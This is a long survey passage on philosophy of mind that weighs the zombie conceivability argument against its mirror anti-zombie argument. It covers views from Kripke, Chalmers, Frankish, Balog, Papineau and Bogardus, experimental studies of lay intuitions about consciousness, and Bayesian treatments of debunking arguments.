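Campbell, Copeland and Deng, in *The Inconceivable Popularity of Conceivability Arguments*, claim that every conceivability argument has a "mirror argument" against it. Kripke's argument starts from the apparent possibility that pain is not C-fibre stimulation, while its mirror starts from the apparent possibility that it is, which contradicts Kripke's conclusion that the two are necessarily distinct. They treat Descartes's argument in the same way, and answer an argument for a necessarily existing God by starting from the premise that God's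 nonexistence is conceivable.

### What a dualist can say about anti-zombies

One reply is that people who think they are conceiving of anti-zombies are really conceiving of something else. Eddy Zemach defended Kripke in this way against an earlier mirror argument. He thought that when we seem to imagine that pain and C-fibre stimulation are identical, we only imagine them always occurring together, which we can do even if they are distinct. Campbell and colleagues answer that two things can always occur together without being one thing. Confusing the two ideas might explain why the identity would seem conceivable even if it were not, but it does not show that the identity is inconceivable. A physicalist could suggest a similar mistake about zombies. Perhaps people imagine a body from the outside without imagining its experiences, and think they have imagined it having none.

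A dualist might also object to the clause saying that the anti-zombies' world contains nothing else. Frankish replies that both arguments ask us to conceive of an absence, either of experience or of non-physical properties. Campbell and colleagues note that Chalmers himself uses a "that's all" clause when he states his argument fully, so the dualist cannot object to such clauses in general. But the two absences are not quite alike, because she can imagine a world without experience just by leaving experience out. She can imagine a conscious world without anything non-physical only if she imagines that experience itself is physical, and she may doubt that she can do this.

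Chalmers grants that physicalism about consciousness may be negatively conceivable at first sight, but he says it is not obviously conceivable in any stronger sense. He suggests that neither side should use its conceivability or inconceivability as a premise. Frankish sees no reason to accept this rule for anti-zombies while allowing a premise about the conceivability of zombies.

Suppose instead that the dualist does find a contradiction in the idea of an anti-zombie. Then no purely physical world could contain our experiences, and since we have them, physicalism is false. Both Frankish and Campbell et al. point out that she would no longer need the zombie argument. Campbell et al. compare her to a burglar who, finding a window latched, breaks down the door, unlatches the window from the inside, then goes back out and climbs in through it. They add that being unsure does not help her, because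 to the extent that she thinks anti-zombies are inconceivable, she should think the zombie argument is unnecessary, and to the extent that she thinks they are conceivable, she should think it fails.

A dualist needs a reason to trust one appearance more than the other, but she does not need a separate refutation of physicalism. If two witnesses contradict each other, you can believe the one who had the better view, even without other evidence. Similarly, a dualist who thinks that only one of the two ideas is coherent could favour zombies because she grasps that idea better. Frankish says that it does not matter if one idea is harder to imagine. It is harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reasoning alone cannot rule out either. That is true, but if an idea is still hard to imagine after a lot of careful thought, this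 can be some evidence that it is incoherent.

### Why it matters whether pain is identical to a brain state

VandenHombergh argues that mirror arguments protect some physicalists better than others. Suppose a physicalist thinks pain is *identical* to some physical state. If this identity is conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, then pain could have been that state. But distinct things are necessarily distinct, so if pain could have been that state, it is that state.

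The argument for physicalism uses the claim that distinct things are necessarily distinct, the companion of Barcan's result that identical things are necessarily identical. A dualist could accept her result and reject its companion, but VandenHombergh thinks they have the same justification. If x and y are a single thing in some possible world, it would be absurd for that thing to be two things in the actual world. The usual proof of the companion does require an extra principle, that whatever is true is necessarily possible. This principle is weaker than S5, and examples like Salmon's do not conflict with it.

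Other physicalists say only that the physical facts *necessitate* pain. VandenHombergh thinks a mirror argument for this view needs S5 or something similar. He describes a small set of possible worlds in which every premise of the zombie argument is true and yet this kind of physicalism is conceivable. The description is consistent because what is possible varies from world to world. He thinks the clause "and nothing else" in Frankish's and Brown's arguments works only because it makes each experience identical to something physical. Otherwise, the clause would contain a hidden claim about necessity, and the dualist could again avoid the conclusion by denying S5.

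He therefore advises physicalists to accept identity. The failure of one argument against a view does not make the view more likely to be true, but he also thinks identity would explain why physical states necessitate experiences. He counts functional states as physical for this purpose, so a human and an octopus could both be in pain by being in the same functional state. Most philosophers think S5 is correct, and if it is, physicalists who do not take his advice lose little.

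### What could break the tie

Perhaps one side can conceive of its case in more detail. Frankish sketches how an anti-zombie's concept of pain could refer to a brain state. The brain state might regularly cause the anti-zombie to use the concept, or the concept might have survived because it indicated that state. This would explain how anti-zombies could think about their pains, but not why those states hurt. A zombie's brain would also contain the same mechanism. More detail about a zombie's neurons would not help the dualist either, since it would not show that the zombie feels nothing.

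Cutter (2023), in *The Inconceivability Argument*, thinks there is a difference, and that it favours dualism. We can conceive of a party that exists wholly in virtue of teenagers drinking, dancing and listening to music, but not of something that is bright pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. Cutter thinks it is just as inconceivable for someone to have a vivid experience of pink wholly in virtue of the movements of colourless atoms. He means that even an ideal reasoner could not form a positive conception of this. If he is right, anti-zombies are not positively conceivable.

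This also makes zombies unnecessary, as Frankish and Campbell and colleagues would predict, and Cutter willingly does without them. He argues directly that physicalism is false because it is inconceivable, and he doubts that everything conceivable is possible. For example, we can conceive of Confucius existing without a set that contains only him, but on a common view this is impossible.

But we can easily explain why being spherical does not make something pink, since a sphere can also be green. The corresponding explanation for experience would be that the same atoms could move in the same way without anyone experiencing pink, which is the zombie intuition again. Cutter relies instead on the general claim that nobody could conceive of facts about structure and dynamics adding up to experience. As with Plantinga's claim about neurons, it is hard to tell whether we see that this is true or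 only fail to see how it could be false.

We could also break the tie by trusting simple claims of possibility more than claims about what could have been necessary. This is reasonable because imagining one world does not tell you about all the others. It also gives a sensible result in the argument about God, since we would trust the judgement that there might have been no God more than the judgement that there might have been a God who exists in every world. Applied to P and Q, this preference favours the dualist over a physicalist who starts from $\Diamond\Box(P \supset Q)$.

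A preference for simple claims gives us no reason to favour either an opponent of physicalism or a physicalist who starts from an identity. "This pain is a brain state" and "this pain is not a brain state" are both claims about a single world, and each has consequences for every other world if identity and distinctness are both necessary.

That leaves independent evidence. Suppose that the apparent coherence of zombies is 1.2 times as probable if dualism is true as if physicalism is, and that the apparent coherence of anti-zombies is 1.2 times as probable if physicalism is true. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their combined effect on the odds is

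$$1.2\times\frac{1}{1.2}=1.$$

Someone who already thought physicalism was twice as probable as dualism should still think so. VandenHombergh believes this leaves physicalists better off, because they can also appeal to causation, simplicity and science's past successes, while the best-known arguments for dualism rely on much the same intuition as the zombie argument. Frankish makes a similar point about Mary, whose story assumes she cannot deduce facts about experience from physical facts. They are right that physicalists have more varied arguments. But against property dualists who accept causal closure, those arguments depend largely on simplicity. Dualists also have at least one argument of another kind, from the repeated failure to explain how thoughts are about things.

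### Perry's antecedent physicalist

Each side also accuses the other of begging the question. An argument does this if you would have no reason to accept one of its premises unless you already accepted its conclusion. The fact that opponents reject a premise doesn't show that an argument begs the question, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject at least one premise.

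In *Knowledge, Possibility, and Consciousness* (2001), John Perry considers how arguments for dualism look to an "antecedent physicalist", someone who already finds physicalism plausible but is willing to give it up for a good reason. He asks whether an argument would give someone who was not already opposed to physicalism a good reason to reject it.

For the antecedent physicalist, a pain is a physical event that makes you wince, so removing the pain leaves something that is not a physical duplicate. Perry argues that we can remove experience and leave everything physical as it was only if experience has no physical effects. Many dualists also think that experience has physical effects. Frankish suggests a way for them to repair the zombie argument. They can imagine a world that looks like ours but in which all causes are physical processes, and argue that zombies could duplicate the people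 in *that* world. But the antecedent physicalist thinks that this is our own world and that pains are among its physical processes, so he will make the same objection.

Wright (2018), in *Counter Conceivability Again*, identifies another assumption that physicalists reject. He argues that conceiving of pain apart from anything physical indicates a real possibility only if our concept of pain, which we get from feeling it, is adequate to the nature of pain. A dualist might defend this assumption with Kripke's point that whatever feels exactly like pain is pain. But that shows only that we can tell from the feeling that something is pain, not that we can learn from it everything about what pain is.

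Dualists have a matching complaint. In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog is willing to accept, for the sake of argument, that conceivability is a guide to possibility except in the case of experience. She explains the exception by saying that when you think about a pain you are having, the pain itself is part of your concept of it. You could then grasp what pain is like without any physical description, even if pain were physical. A dualist can agree that this is consistent with physicalism but object that it gives someone who isn't already trying to save physicalism no reason to make the exception. The dualist can also imagine someone who is already a dualist asking why she should accept causal closure.

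Perry's test is reasonable if the antecedent physicalist has evidence for his view and wants to know whether a new argument outweighs it. If physicalism is only where he happened to start, an antecedent dualist is equally entitled to use the test, and both will keep the views they started with.

### Balog's stalemate

Balog once thought that the zombie argument refuted itself. If zombies are possible, Chalmers has a zombie twin who gives the same argument in a world where physicalism is true, so something must be wrong with the argument. Chalmers replies that his twin's argument, unlike his own, has a false premise, because it assumes that somebody in the twin's world is conscious. In *Illuminati, zombies and metaphysical gridlock*, Balog answers that the twin's word "pain" would refer to a brain state that he really is in. But she now accepts that her refutation fails against a version that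 relies on positive conceivability, because that version requires a grasp of what pain is like, which a zombie does not have.

Balog now thinks neither side can refute the other. The physicalist says that purely physical minds are conceivable, so conceivability cannot guarantee possibility. The dualist says that conceivability does guarantee possibility and that zombies are conceivable, so purely physical minds are not conceivable. "Where you end up depends on what you take as your starting point," Balog writes. She thinks experiments cannot help either, because the property dualists she has in mind expect the same results as physicalists.

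In *Illuminati*, Balog tentatively suggested that there may be no factual dispute between physicalists and dualists. In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, she argues that both views are true. On her account, the two sides use different concepts of property and necessity to describe the same reality. She compares them to people who use Celsius and Fahrenheit and disagree about whether today is twice as hot as yesterday. We can settle that dispute by describing the temperatures in a more basic way, but she thinks physicalists and dualists have no such description to share.

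This does not follow from the stalemate. A question can have one right answer even if nobody can find it, and Balog accepts that others may reasonably disagree with her. It is also hard to see how both views could be true if metaphysical possibility is what could have been the case in the broadest sense. The dualist is right if and only if there is a real sense in which the same physical facts could have held without pain. Even if neither side can refute the other, one view may be more probable. Balog doubts that we can weigh the overall advantages of the two views, but that is a further claim about the evidence, and physicalists who rely on simplicity would reject it.

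The stalemate also does not show that nobody's belief is justified, since someone can have evidence for a view and still fail to persuade an opponent. If zombies seem possible to a dualist and anti-zombies still seem incoherent to her after careful thought, she may have some justification for her view even though her argument will not persuade a physicalist. But if anti-zombies seem just as coherent to her as zombies do, she herself has a reason to doubt that whatever she can conceive is possible.

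## Where the intuitions come from and whether explaining them removes their weight

If zombies seem coherent to one careful philosopher and anti-zombies to another, it may help to ask why. Some physicalists think psychology can explain why experience seems non-physical, and that it would seem so even if physicalism were true. This would be a debunking explanation, which explains why people have an intuition without relying on the intuition being true.

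Different studies of "dualist intuitions" can measure different things. Someone may have the intuition that pain is distinct from any brain process, that a brain could be in the same state without pain, that science could never explain pain, or that a person's mind continues after death. People can have one of these intuitions without the others. For example, a property dualist may expect death to end all experience, and Levine thought that physicalists cannot explain how pain feels but did not conclude that pain is non-physical.

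### Pain, brains and water

Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, asked lay people whether pain is just brain activity and whether brain activity can fully explain it. In the first study, 58 people recruited online read two short stories. In one, neuroscientists find that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region, and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. In the other, chemists make similar discoveries about water and H₂O. Afterwards, 79 per cent agreed that the feeling of pain is just activity in that region, and 81 per cent agreed that the activity fully explains the properties of pain. Average ratings for pain and water did not differ significantly.

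The story about neuroscience may have persuaded them. In a second study, of 64 people, Díaz varied how much of the science participants read, and one group read none. This made no detectable difference, but with only about twenty people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. 77 and 81 per cent agreed with the two claims, although people agreed more readily about water.

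A different description of pain had a larger effect. In a third study, 60 people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that it remains controversial whether they are the same thing. Only 57 per cent agreed that pain is just brain activity, and 47 per cent agreed that brain activity fully explains it. Díaz and two other coders then classified the reasons given by the 26 people who denied that pain is just brain activity. Fifteen objected, for example, that pain is more than neural activity, and fifteen objected that the science was incomplete or poor. Four people gave both kinds of reason. The coders often disagreed, so these numbers are rough.

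In the last study, Díaz combined each participant's answers into a single score. Of the 119 participants, 41 per cent leaned towards thinking that consciousness poses a special problem and 48 per cent leaned against. People who had a lower opinion of the science in the story were more likely to see a problem. Neither their measured reflectiveness nor their measured attention to their own feelings made a significant difference. Díaz concludes that doubts about the science, rather than anything about consciousness, cause the intuition, and takes this to suggest that there is no hard problem.

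That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. People may think poorly of research that seems to imply pain is brain activity because they already think it cannot be. Díaz tried to rule this out by checking whether attention to one's own feelings accounted for the link. But he measured this attention with questions like whether examining your feelings helps you solve personal problems, and you can find that helpful without ever having wondered whether pain is physical.

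The studies also measured what people believe, which may differ from what seems true to them. Some physicalists believe pain is a brain process but say it still seems to be something else. They would have agreed with Díaz's statements. So the results are evidence that most people are not convinced dualists, but not that most people lack dualist intuitions.

An earlier study by Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo also found mixed results. Only 7 per cent of participants denied that science could one day fully explain having headaches. But the more a phenomenon seemed to involve subjective experience, the less willing people were to say that science could explain it.

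### Whether lay people think about experience as philosophers do

Philosophers often say that consciousness is obvious to anyone who has it. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, argues that if this is right, we should expect lay people to put seeing red and feeling pain in the same category, as philosophers do. But in 2010, Sytsma and Edouard Machery found that lay people generally said a simple robot could see red but not feel pain, while most philosophers denied both. Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, extend this work across cultures and argue that the philosophers' concept of consciousness is not widespread. If so, many people could not be puzzled about consciousness in the way philosophers are.

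However, "seeing red" can also mean detecting red, which a camera can do. Someone who uses the phrase this way can say that the robot sees red without believing that it experiences anything.

Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, adds that ordinary English has no word for consciousness in the philosophers' sense. In a large database of conversations with children and adolescents, he found the word "hurt" 4,348 times but only one child using a word like "conscious", in a story about a sick rabbit. Sytsma and Fischer, in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, found a similar problem with "experience", which outside academic writing mostly refers to knowledge, sources of knowledge or public events. This makes surveys hard to design, but people can have a thought without a word for it. A child who doesn't know the word "conscious" can still wonder whether grass looks the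 same to her friend.

Some of the results Reuter reviews bear directly on Kripke's argument. Kripke relied on the claim that whatever feels exactly like pain is pain, and many philosophers also think that nobody can have a pain without feeling it. Reuter and Sytsma asked participants about badly injured soldiers who feel nothing until the battle is over. About 70 per cent said that such a soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it. In another study, 65 per cent said that a woman who seems to feel a pain in her ankle might only be hallucinating it. Later researchers have argued that people use "pain" in more than one way, sometimes for a condition of the body and sometimes for a feeling. Kripke could therefore restate his argument in terms of the *feeling* of pain and ask whether C-fibres could fire without it, but he could not assume that everyone uses the word "pain" as he does.

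### Zombies and duplicates

In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma (2021) suspected that the word "zombie" is partly responsible for the intuition that zombies are conceivable. When a word has several related meanings, the most common one can keep influencing readers even if the context rules it out. Philosophers say that their zombies do not have the rotting flesh or blank faces of film zombies. But film zombies also lack conscious experience, and the word may lead people to think the same of a creature they would otherwise take to be conscious.

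The researchers could not just ask lay people whether zombies are conceivable, because in a preliminary study about a quarter of participants said that the same case was both conceivable and contradictory, or that it was neither. Instead, they asked people to imagine scientists making an exact physical copy of a person, which behaves just like the original but in which "all is dark inside". Half the participants read a version that called the copy a "zombie", and half read one that called it a "duplicate". Everyone then rated several statements about what the copy would be like.

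Of 638 eligible participants, 247 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Of these, 188 clearly accepted that the copy had a brain like the original's and behaved in the same way. The percentages of this group who denied each statement were:

| Statement denied | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32 | 20 |
| It would have an inner mental life, with feelings and emotions | 40 | 20 |
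| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31 | 16 |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31 | 22 |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, and the one in the first row was significant only on a one-sided test. Fischer and Sytsma conclude that the word "zombie" accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of zombies. They think the 15 to 20 per cent who still found zombies conceivable when they read "duplicate" should defer to the majority, since nothing suggests that the minority understood the case better.

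In *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, Chalmers (2022) replies that Fischer and Sytsma asked the wrong question. People say that a zombie is not conscious because zombies lack consciousness by definition. He would say that a duplicate of him would be conscious, because he thinks that the actual laws of nature ensure this. The zombie argument requires only that an unconscious duplicate be conceivable, and participants were not asked about that in either version of the story. He adds that philosophers made the same argument for years with labels such as "imitation man" and "absent qualia", apparently with as much success. Frankish (2022) agrees with Fischer and Sytsma that the effect of the label "zombie" undercuts the evidence that zombies are conceivable.

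Chalmers has the stronger argument here. The phrase "all is dark inside" was meant to tell participants that the duplicate has no experience, but another of Fischer and Sytsma's preliminary studies suggested that people can take it to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings". Participants who said that the duplicate was conscious may have misunderstood the phrase or been predicting what would happen if scientists really made one. Their answers are not careful judgements that zombies are inconceivable, so they give philosophers who have thought about the question little reason to change their minds.

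Anthony Peressini used plainer language in a study that asked undergraduates whether there could be a person physically and behaviourally identical to them but with no inner experience. About 12 per cent accepted this. Only 8 per cent accepted that a medical procedure could remove their inner experience without affecting their brain. Some respondents may have been thinking about what doctors could actually do, which is not the kind of possibility that matters here. Still, these studies don't support the idea that zombies seem possible to nearly everyone.

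### Death, souls and new experiences

Some psychologists think that people naturally regard minds as separable from bodies, and they often cite beliefs about death as evidence. Clark Barrett and colleagues tested this in a 2021 study of six populations, including several non-Western societies. Like earlier researchers, they found that people thought psychological traits, such as knowledge and desires, were more likely than bodily ones to continue after death. But in every population, most participants gave mostly non-dualist answers. Barrett and colleagues concluded that people can think in dualist terms but don't do so by default.

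This is evidence about substance dualism, which makes it easier to believe that a person survives death. It bears little on zombies, because someone can think the mind ends with the brain and still think the same brain could have existed without experience. The two may be loosely connected, though. Fischer and Sytsma found that more religious participants were slightly less willing to say that the manufactured copy was conscious, perhaps because they thought it would have no soul.

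Iris Berent's five experiments, published in 2023, are closer to the story of Mary. She found that lay people expect seeing colour for the first time to change a person more than learning how colour vision works. But they also expected the new experience to change the person's *body*, and the more bodily an experience seemed to them, the more they thought it would transform someone. So people can agree with Jackson that Mary would gain something important without thinking of it as non-physical. Berent traces the hard problem partly to people's habits of regarding minds as distinct from bodies and placing a person's essence in the body. She accepts that this leaves open whether consciousness is physical.

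### An intuition that survives disbelief

David Papineau is a physicalist, but he writes that "we feel it is obvious that conscious states are not material states". Bogardus (2012), in *Undefeated dualism*, quotes similar remarks from other philosophers who reject dualism. Christopher Hill said that applying neuroscientific concepts to a pain he is attending to would be like applying them to a patch of blue sky. Peter van Inwagen said it looks to him as if a collection of molecules couldn't have his feeling of pain, "except for the fact that it does".

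Bogardus tries to produce this intuition by asking you to imagine that you are in severe pain while a device shows you your own brain in perfect detail. You attend to how the pain feels and think of it as "this", then pick out any brain state and think of it as "that". It may seem to you that this is not that. It may also seem that this could occur without that. The second claim is stronger, because two properties can arguably be different even if nothing could have one without the other, as with being triangular and being three-sided.

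Papineau thinks that even physicalists cannot fully rid themselves of the intuition of distinctness. Polcyn (2010) explains Papineau's reasoning in *The Conceivability Argument and the Intuition of Dualism*. If you do not know that Cicero was Tully, you may think that they could have been two people. Once you know, you can no longer think that Cicero might not have been Tully, unless you are thinking of a description, such as "the greatest Roman orator", that might have fitted somebody else. We do not pick out pain by such a description. So a physicalist who wholly believed that pain is the firing of C-fibres should stop finding it possible for one to occur without the other. Physicalists still find it possible, so Papineau concludes that at some intuitive level they do not believe their own theory. He thinks the explanatory gap is just this disbelief, which makes it seem that something remains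 to be explained.

### Two ways of thinking about one thing

The most popular physicalist explanation of the intuition is that we have two unconnected ways of thinking about the same thing. We think of pain with concepts we get from feeling it, and of brain processes with concepts from science. We can't get from one to the other by reasoning alone. According to Thomas Nagel, we notice that our concepts reveal no necessary connection and are tempted to conclude that there isn't one. Hill thinks a psychological mechanism makes us believe that two things could exist separately whenever we find no such connection between our concepts of them and have no other strong reason to identify them.

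Papineau adds that when you think about a pain as a feeling, you produce a faint copy of it or attend to a pain you already have. You do neither when you think about C-fibres, so the scientific thought seems to leave the feeling out. Papineau says this impression comes from confusing using the feeling with mentioning it. The scientific thought may still be about the feeling even though it doesn't use it, just as you can think about laughing gas under the name "N₂O" without imagining anyone laughing.

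Philosophers call this approach the phenomenal concept strategy, because it appeals to the special nature of our concepts of experience. Loar's comparison with recognising a cactus is another example. Chalmers objects that the strategy fails whether or not zombies would have these concepts. If they would not, physics leaves out something about the concepts, so a physicalist cannot use them. If they would, he says, the concepts cannot explain what we know about our own experience, because zombies have no experience to know about. A physicalist can reply that the second argument assumes a physical duplicate could lack experience, which physicalists deny.

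Ross (2013), in *Inconceivable Minds*, agrees with Chalmers that the strategy works only if zombies would share our position with regard to knowledge of consciousness. But she argues that the usual physicalist account of what zombies believe leads to descriptions of inconceivable minds. She thinks physicalists should reconsider whether zombies are conceivable and put less effort into explaining how they could be.

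Two other explanations do not depend on any special feature of concepts of experience. Polger thinks that we do not know enough about what makes something the brain state it is, so an identity between a brain state and a pain can seem as if it might have been false even if it is true. Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2011) suggest that we have two ways of deciding whether something has a mind. One is slow and deliberate, and the other is a fast, automatic response to simple cues such as eyes and movement. When we think about a lump of grey matter, we may conclude from theory that it is in pain, but the fast process detects no cues, so we do not feel that it is. This might explain why it is hard to see a brain process as a pain. But it does not easily explain why zombies seem possible, because a zombie has eyes and moves just as we do, so the fast process should make us feel that it is conscious.

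### Chalmers's meta-problem

In 2018, Chalmers gave the name "meta-problem of consciousness" to the problem of explaining why we think consciousness poses a hard problem. He asks for an explanation that does not mention conscious experience, such as an account of what happens in people's brains that leads them to say "physical processes could never explain this". Sękowski and Rorot (2021) think that physicalists and their opponents can agree on how to state this problem and can investigate it together.

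Explaining why consciousness puzzles us might help either side. If the brain mechanisms behind the puzzlement are also involved in being conscious, we could learn something about consciousness itself by studying them. If they would make us puzzled whatever consciousness was, the puzzlement would be weak evidence that experience is non-physical. Irvine warns that some people may not have these intuitions at all, which does not fit well with the explanations proposed so far. For instance, if everyone has two unconnected ways of thinking about pain, we need to know why so many of Díaz's participants readily agreed that pain is just brain activity. Papineau could reply that they agreed with the theory but would still feel the intuition if they attended to a pain, though nobody seems to have tested this.

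### The debunking argument

These explanations support physicalism only indirectly. We can set out the argument as follows:

1. A certain psychological process causes people's intuition that experience is not physical.
2. The process would cause this intuition just as reliably if experience were physical.
3. If an intuition would be just as likely whether or not it was true, having it is no evidence that it is true.
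4. So the intuition is no evidence that experience is not physical.

Even if the argument succeeds, experience may not be physical, and dualists may have other evidence. The second premise matters as much as the first, because a belief can have a causal explanation and still be true and justified. There is presumably a complete account of how light, your eyes and your brain cause you to believe that there is a table in front of you. This does not debunk your belief, because the table is part of the account and you would probably not have had the belief without the table. An explanation of the dualist's intuition debunks it only if the dualist would have had the intuition whether or not dualism was true.

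Suppose that people would have the intuition with a probability of 0.9 if dualism were true, but only 0.3 if physicalism were true. The likelihood ratio is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.3}=3,$$

so someone who began with even odds should now think that dualism has a probability of 75 per cent. Then psychologists discover a process that would give people the intuition with a probability of 0.9 even if physicalism were true. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the probability of dualism returns to 50 per cent. Someone who had first thought physicalism twice as likely as dualism would go back to thinking so. The discovery removes evidence for dualism without adding any for physicalism.

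The dualist may ask why physicalists assume the second figure is high, but she also needs a reason to think it is low. As in the comparison with lightning, an experience could be a brain process without seeming like one to the person who has it. So even before psychologists have worked out the details, we might expect physical creatures to find physicalism hard to believe.

### Bogardus's defence of the intuition

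Bogardus argues that none of the proposed explanations defeats the intuition. He thinks an undercutting defeater has to make it irrational to stay as confident in a belief as before, and he gives two main reasons why the explanations do not do this.

One is that most of them would cast doubt on far too much. It seems obvious to him that pain is not the misalignment of two floorboards. Floorboards have no eyes and do not move by themselves, so the fast process that Fiala and colleagues describe would detect no mind in them either. If its failure to detect a mind should make us doubt that pain is distinct from a brain process, it should also make us doubt that pain is distinct from misaligned floorboards. If Polger is right that we know too little about brain states to trust our judgements about what they are, perhaps we should also doubt that brain states are not earthquakes. No reasoning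 connects the concept of pain to the concept of angiogenesis, the growth of blood vessels, but we still know that pain is not angiogenesis.

A physicalist can accept that the intuition is poor evidence in all these cases, because we have better evidence that pain is not misaligned floorboards or growing blood vessels. Floorboards are often out of line when nobody is hurt, and blood vessels often grow painlessly, so we would know this even if we had no intuitions about pain. We have no comparable evidence that pain is distinct from a brain process that occurs whenever someone is in pain. So the explanations can discredit the intuition without undermining everything we know about what pain is not.

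Bogardus's other reason is harder to answer. If we merely failed to see a connection between two concepts, he says, we should be undecided about whether they are concepts of the same thing. Suppose all you know about the name "Chomolungma" is that it names something. You can't connect it with Mount Everest, but you also have no impression that the two are different, and if someone tells you they are the same, you easily believe it. By contrast, the claim that this pain is that brain state seems false, and to many people it still seems false after they have heard all the arguments for it.

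This is a serious problem for Nagel, Hill and Polger, whose explanations seem to predict indecision. Papineau's does better, since the feeling that something is left out could make the identity seem false and not merely unproved, but Bogardus offers two counterexamples. If a friend said that pain is the same feeling as euphoria, your thought of each would leave out something that is in the other, but you could still trust your judgement that they differ. If you decide to call Smith's favourite colour "Kevin" without knowing what it is, the name gives you no image of red, but you do not conclude that Kevin isn't red.

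Papineau can reply that the euphoria example compares two feelings, while his explanation concerns a feeling and a scientific description. He can answer the other example by saying that we expect a scientific description, but not an arbitrary name like "Kevin", to tell us what something is. These replies narrow his explanation, but they also make it depend on a further claim about what we expect from scientific descriptions, and he needs evidence for that claim.

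Bogardus goes further and says that we ought to believe dualism, since nothing has defeated the intuition. He thinks that arguments for physicalism will not defeat it either, because a deductive argument is only as probable as all its premises taken together, and dualism may seem more obvious than the premises do together. Someone to whom dualism is obvious should suspect a mistake in the argument even if she cannot find it. Jackson reasoned the same way when he gave up the knowledge argument because he was confident in causal closure.

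This works only if the intuition justifies near certainty. The physicalists Bogardus quotes share the intuition but do not think it does. A physicalist can also offer several pieces of evidence that each shift the odds a little, instead of one proof that is more obvious than the intuition. And although Bogardus rejects the explanations one at a time, someone might reasonably think it fairly likely that one of them, or some combination, is right without knowing which. This would reduce the weight of the intuition even if no single explanation were probable enough to do so.

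### Whether the dualist knows experience directly

A dualist may object that she is not relying on an intuition. When you are in pain, you do not infer this from how things seem, so perhaps no account of psychological mechanisms could undermine your knowledge of it. If a debunking explanation also applied to the belief that we have experiences, it would lead to the view that we are not conscious at all, which Balog (2023) argues against on a priori grounds.

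But knowing that you are in pain is different from knowing that pain is not physical. Balog accepts that we know the first, but doesn't think it refutes physicalism. To do that, the feeling would also have to reveal the nature of pain, which is similar to Wright's objection to conceivability arguments. Loar and Papineau suggest that we might expect it to because we think about pain by means of the feeling itself, and so assume that if pain were physical, it would seem physical to us. They think this assumption is an illusion. The dualist can reject their explanation, but she then has to defend the claim that experience reveals its own nature, and she can't do that just by pointing to her pain.

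Dualists who accept causal closure face a further difficulty, because on their view a dualist who says that pain is not physical has a zombie twin who would say the same thing for the same physical reasons. Given those physical facts, she is no more likely to say it if dualism is true than if it is false. She can still claim to know something her twin does not, because she has a pain and her twin has none. But a physicalist hears only her arguments, which her twin would also give.

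### Whether debunking spreads to physicalism

If a psychological explanation is enough to discredit an intuition, physicalists' intuitions may be discredited too. Some physicalists, like Smart, find it incredible that anything could escape physical explanation. A dualist could attribute this reaction to the physicalists' education, the prestige of science or the opinions of their colleagues. Perhaps equally ordinary causes explain why simple theories seem more likely to be true, or why anti-zombies seem conceivable.

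The same test applies to all of these. If philosophers would have found non-physical sensations incredible whether or not there were any, their incredulity is no evidence for physicalism. This does not discredit the physiological evidence for closure, because experiments could have turned out differently if non-physical minds affected neurons. The appeal to simplicity is more vulnerable. If we prefer simple theories only because they are easier to think about, our preference is no evidence about consciousness, and physicalists lose much of their case against property dualists who accept closure. But dualists also need simplicity to reject theories like Gosse's.

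### Polcyn's use of the intuition against the zombie argument

Polcyn thinks that Papineau's account can do more than weaken the dualist's evidence. He uses it to attack the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible. His argument is roughly this:

1. If someone believes that pain is the firing of C-fibres, it should not seem possible to him that one could occur without the other.
2. It does seem possible, even to committed physicalists.
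3. The best explanation is that they still have the intuition that pain and C-fibre firing are distinct.
4. They could have this intuition even if it were false.
5. So the fact that zombies are conceivable does not imply that they are possible.

He prefers this to the phenomenal concept strategy, which he thinks begs the question. He says that if conceivability guarantees possibility, Loar's and Papineau's accounts of our concepts cannot show that pain is physical, so Loar and Papineau have to refute that principle first.

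This is too hard on them, for the same reason that Chalmers's objection to Loar was. They need to show only that the zombie argument does not refute physicalism, and the dualist has to support the argument's premises.

Polcyn's own argument is open to a similar complaint. His fourth step says that the intuition of distinctness is compatible with physicalism, because physicalists can presumably explain the intuition in a way that makes it false. Chalmers could accept that having the intuition is compatible with physicalism, since people have many false intuitions. But his principle concerns ideal conceivability, which would survive unlimited reflection. If a stubborn intuition makes zombies seem conceivable to us, perhaps a perfect reasoner without that intuition would find them incoherent. That would be a reason to doubt that zombies are ideally conceivable, but not a reason to doubt the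 step from ideal conceivability to possibility.

So Polcyn's argument works better against the first premise of the zombie argument than against the second. It gives physicalists who find zombies conceivable a reason to distrust that judgement, since they already believe the intuition behind the judgement is false. A dualist believes the intuition is true, so she will need some other reason to distrust her judgement.

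### Who owes what after a sketch

Bogardus is right that merely suggesting a mistake does not defeat an intuition. It seems obvious that the Prime Minister is not a prime number. Someone might say, "Perhaps you have only failed to see that he is one", but this should not worry you. Similarly, a physicalist who says only that the dualist *may* be under an illusion has given her no reason to change her mind. Hill accepts this, and says that to explain an intuition away, a philosopher has to describe the mechanism that produces it and provide evidence that the mechanism is unreliable.

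The physicalist therefore has the burden of showing both that the process he describes actually causes the intuition and that it would do so even if dualism were false. Experiments could help with the first part, because the explanations make different predictions. If Papineau is right, for instance, the intuition should be stronger when people attend to a pain than when they read about one. If Fiala and colleagues are right, people should find it easier to accept that a brain process is a pain when they can see the face and movements of the person whose brain it is.

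A sketch can still have some effect before anyone has done these experiments. Suppose that the dualist thinks Papineau's explanation has an even chance of being right. If it is right, the probability of her having the intuition under physicalism is 0.9, and if it is wrong, she keeps her earlier figure of 0.3. The overall probability is then

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.6,$$

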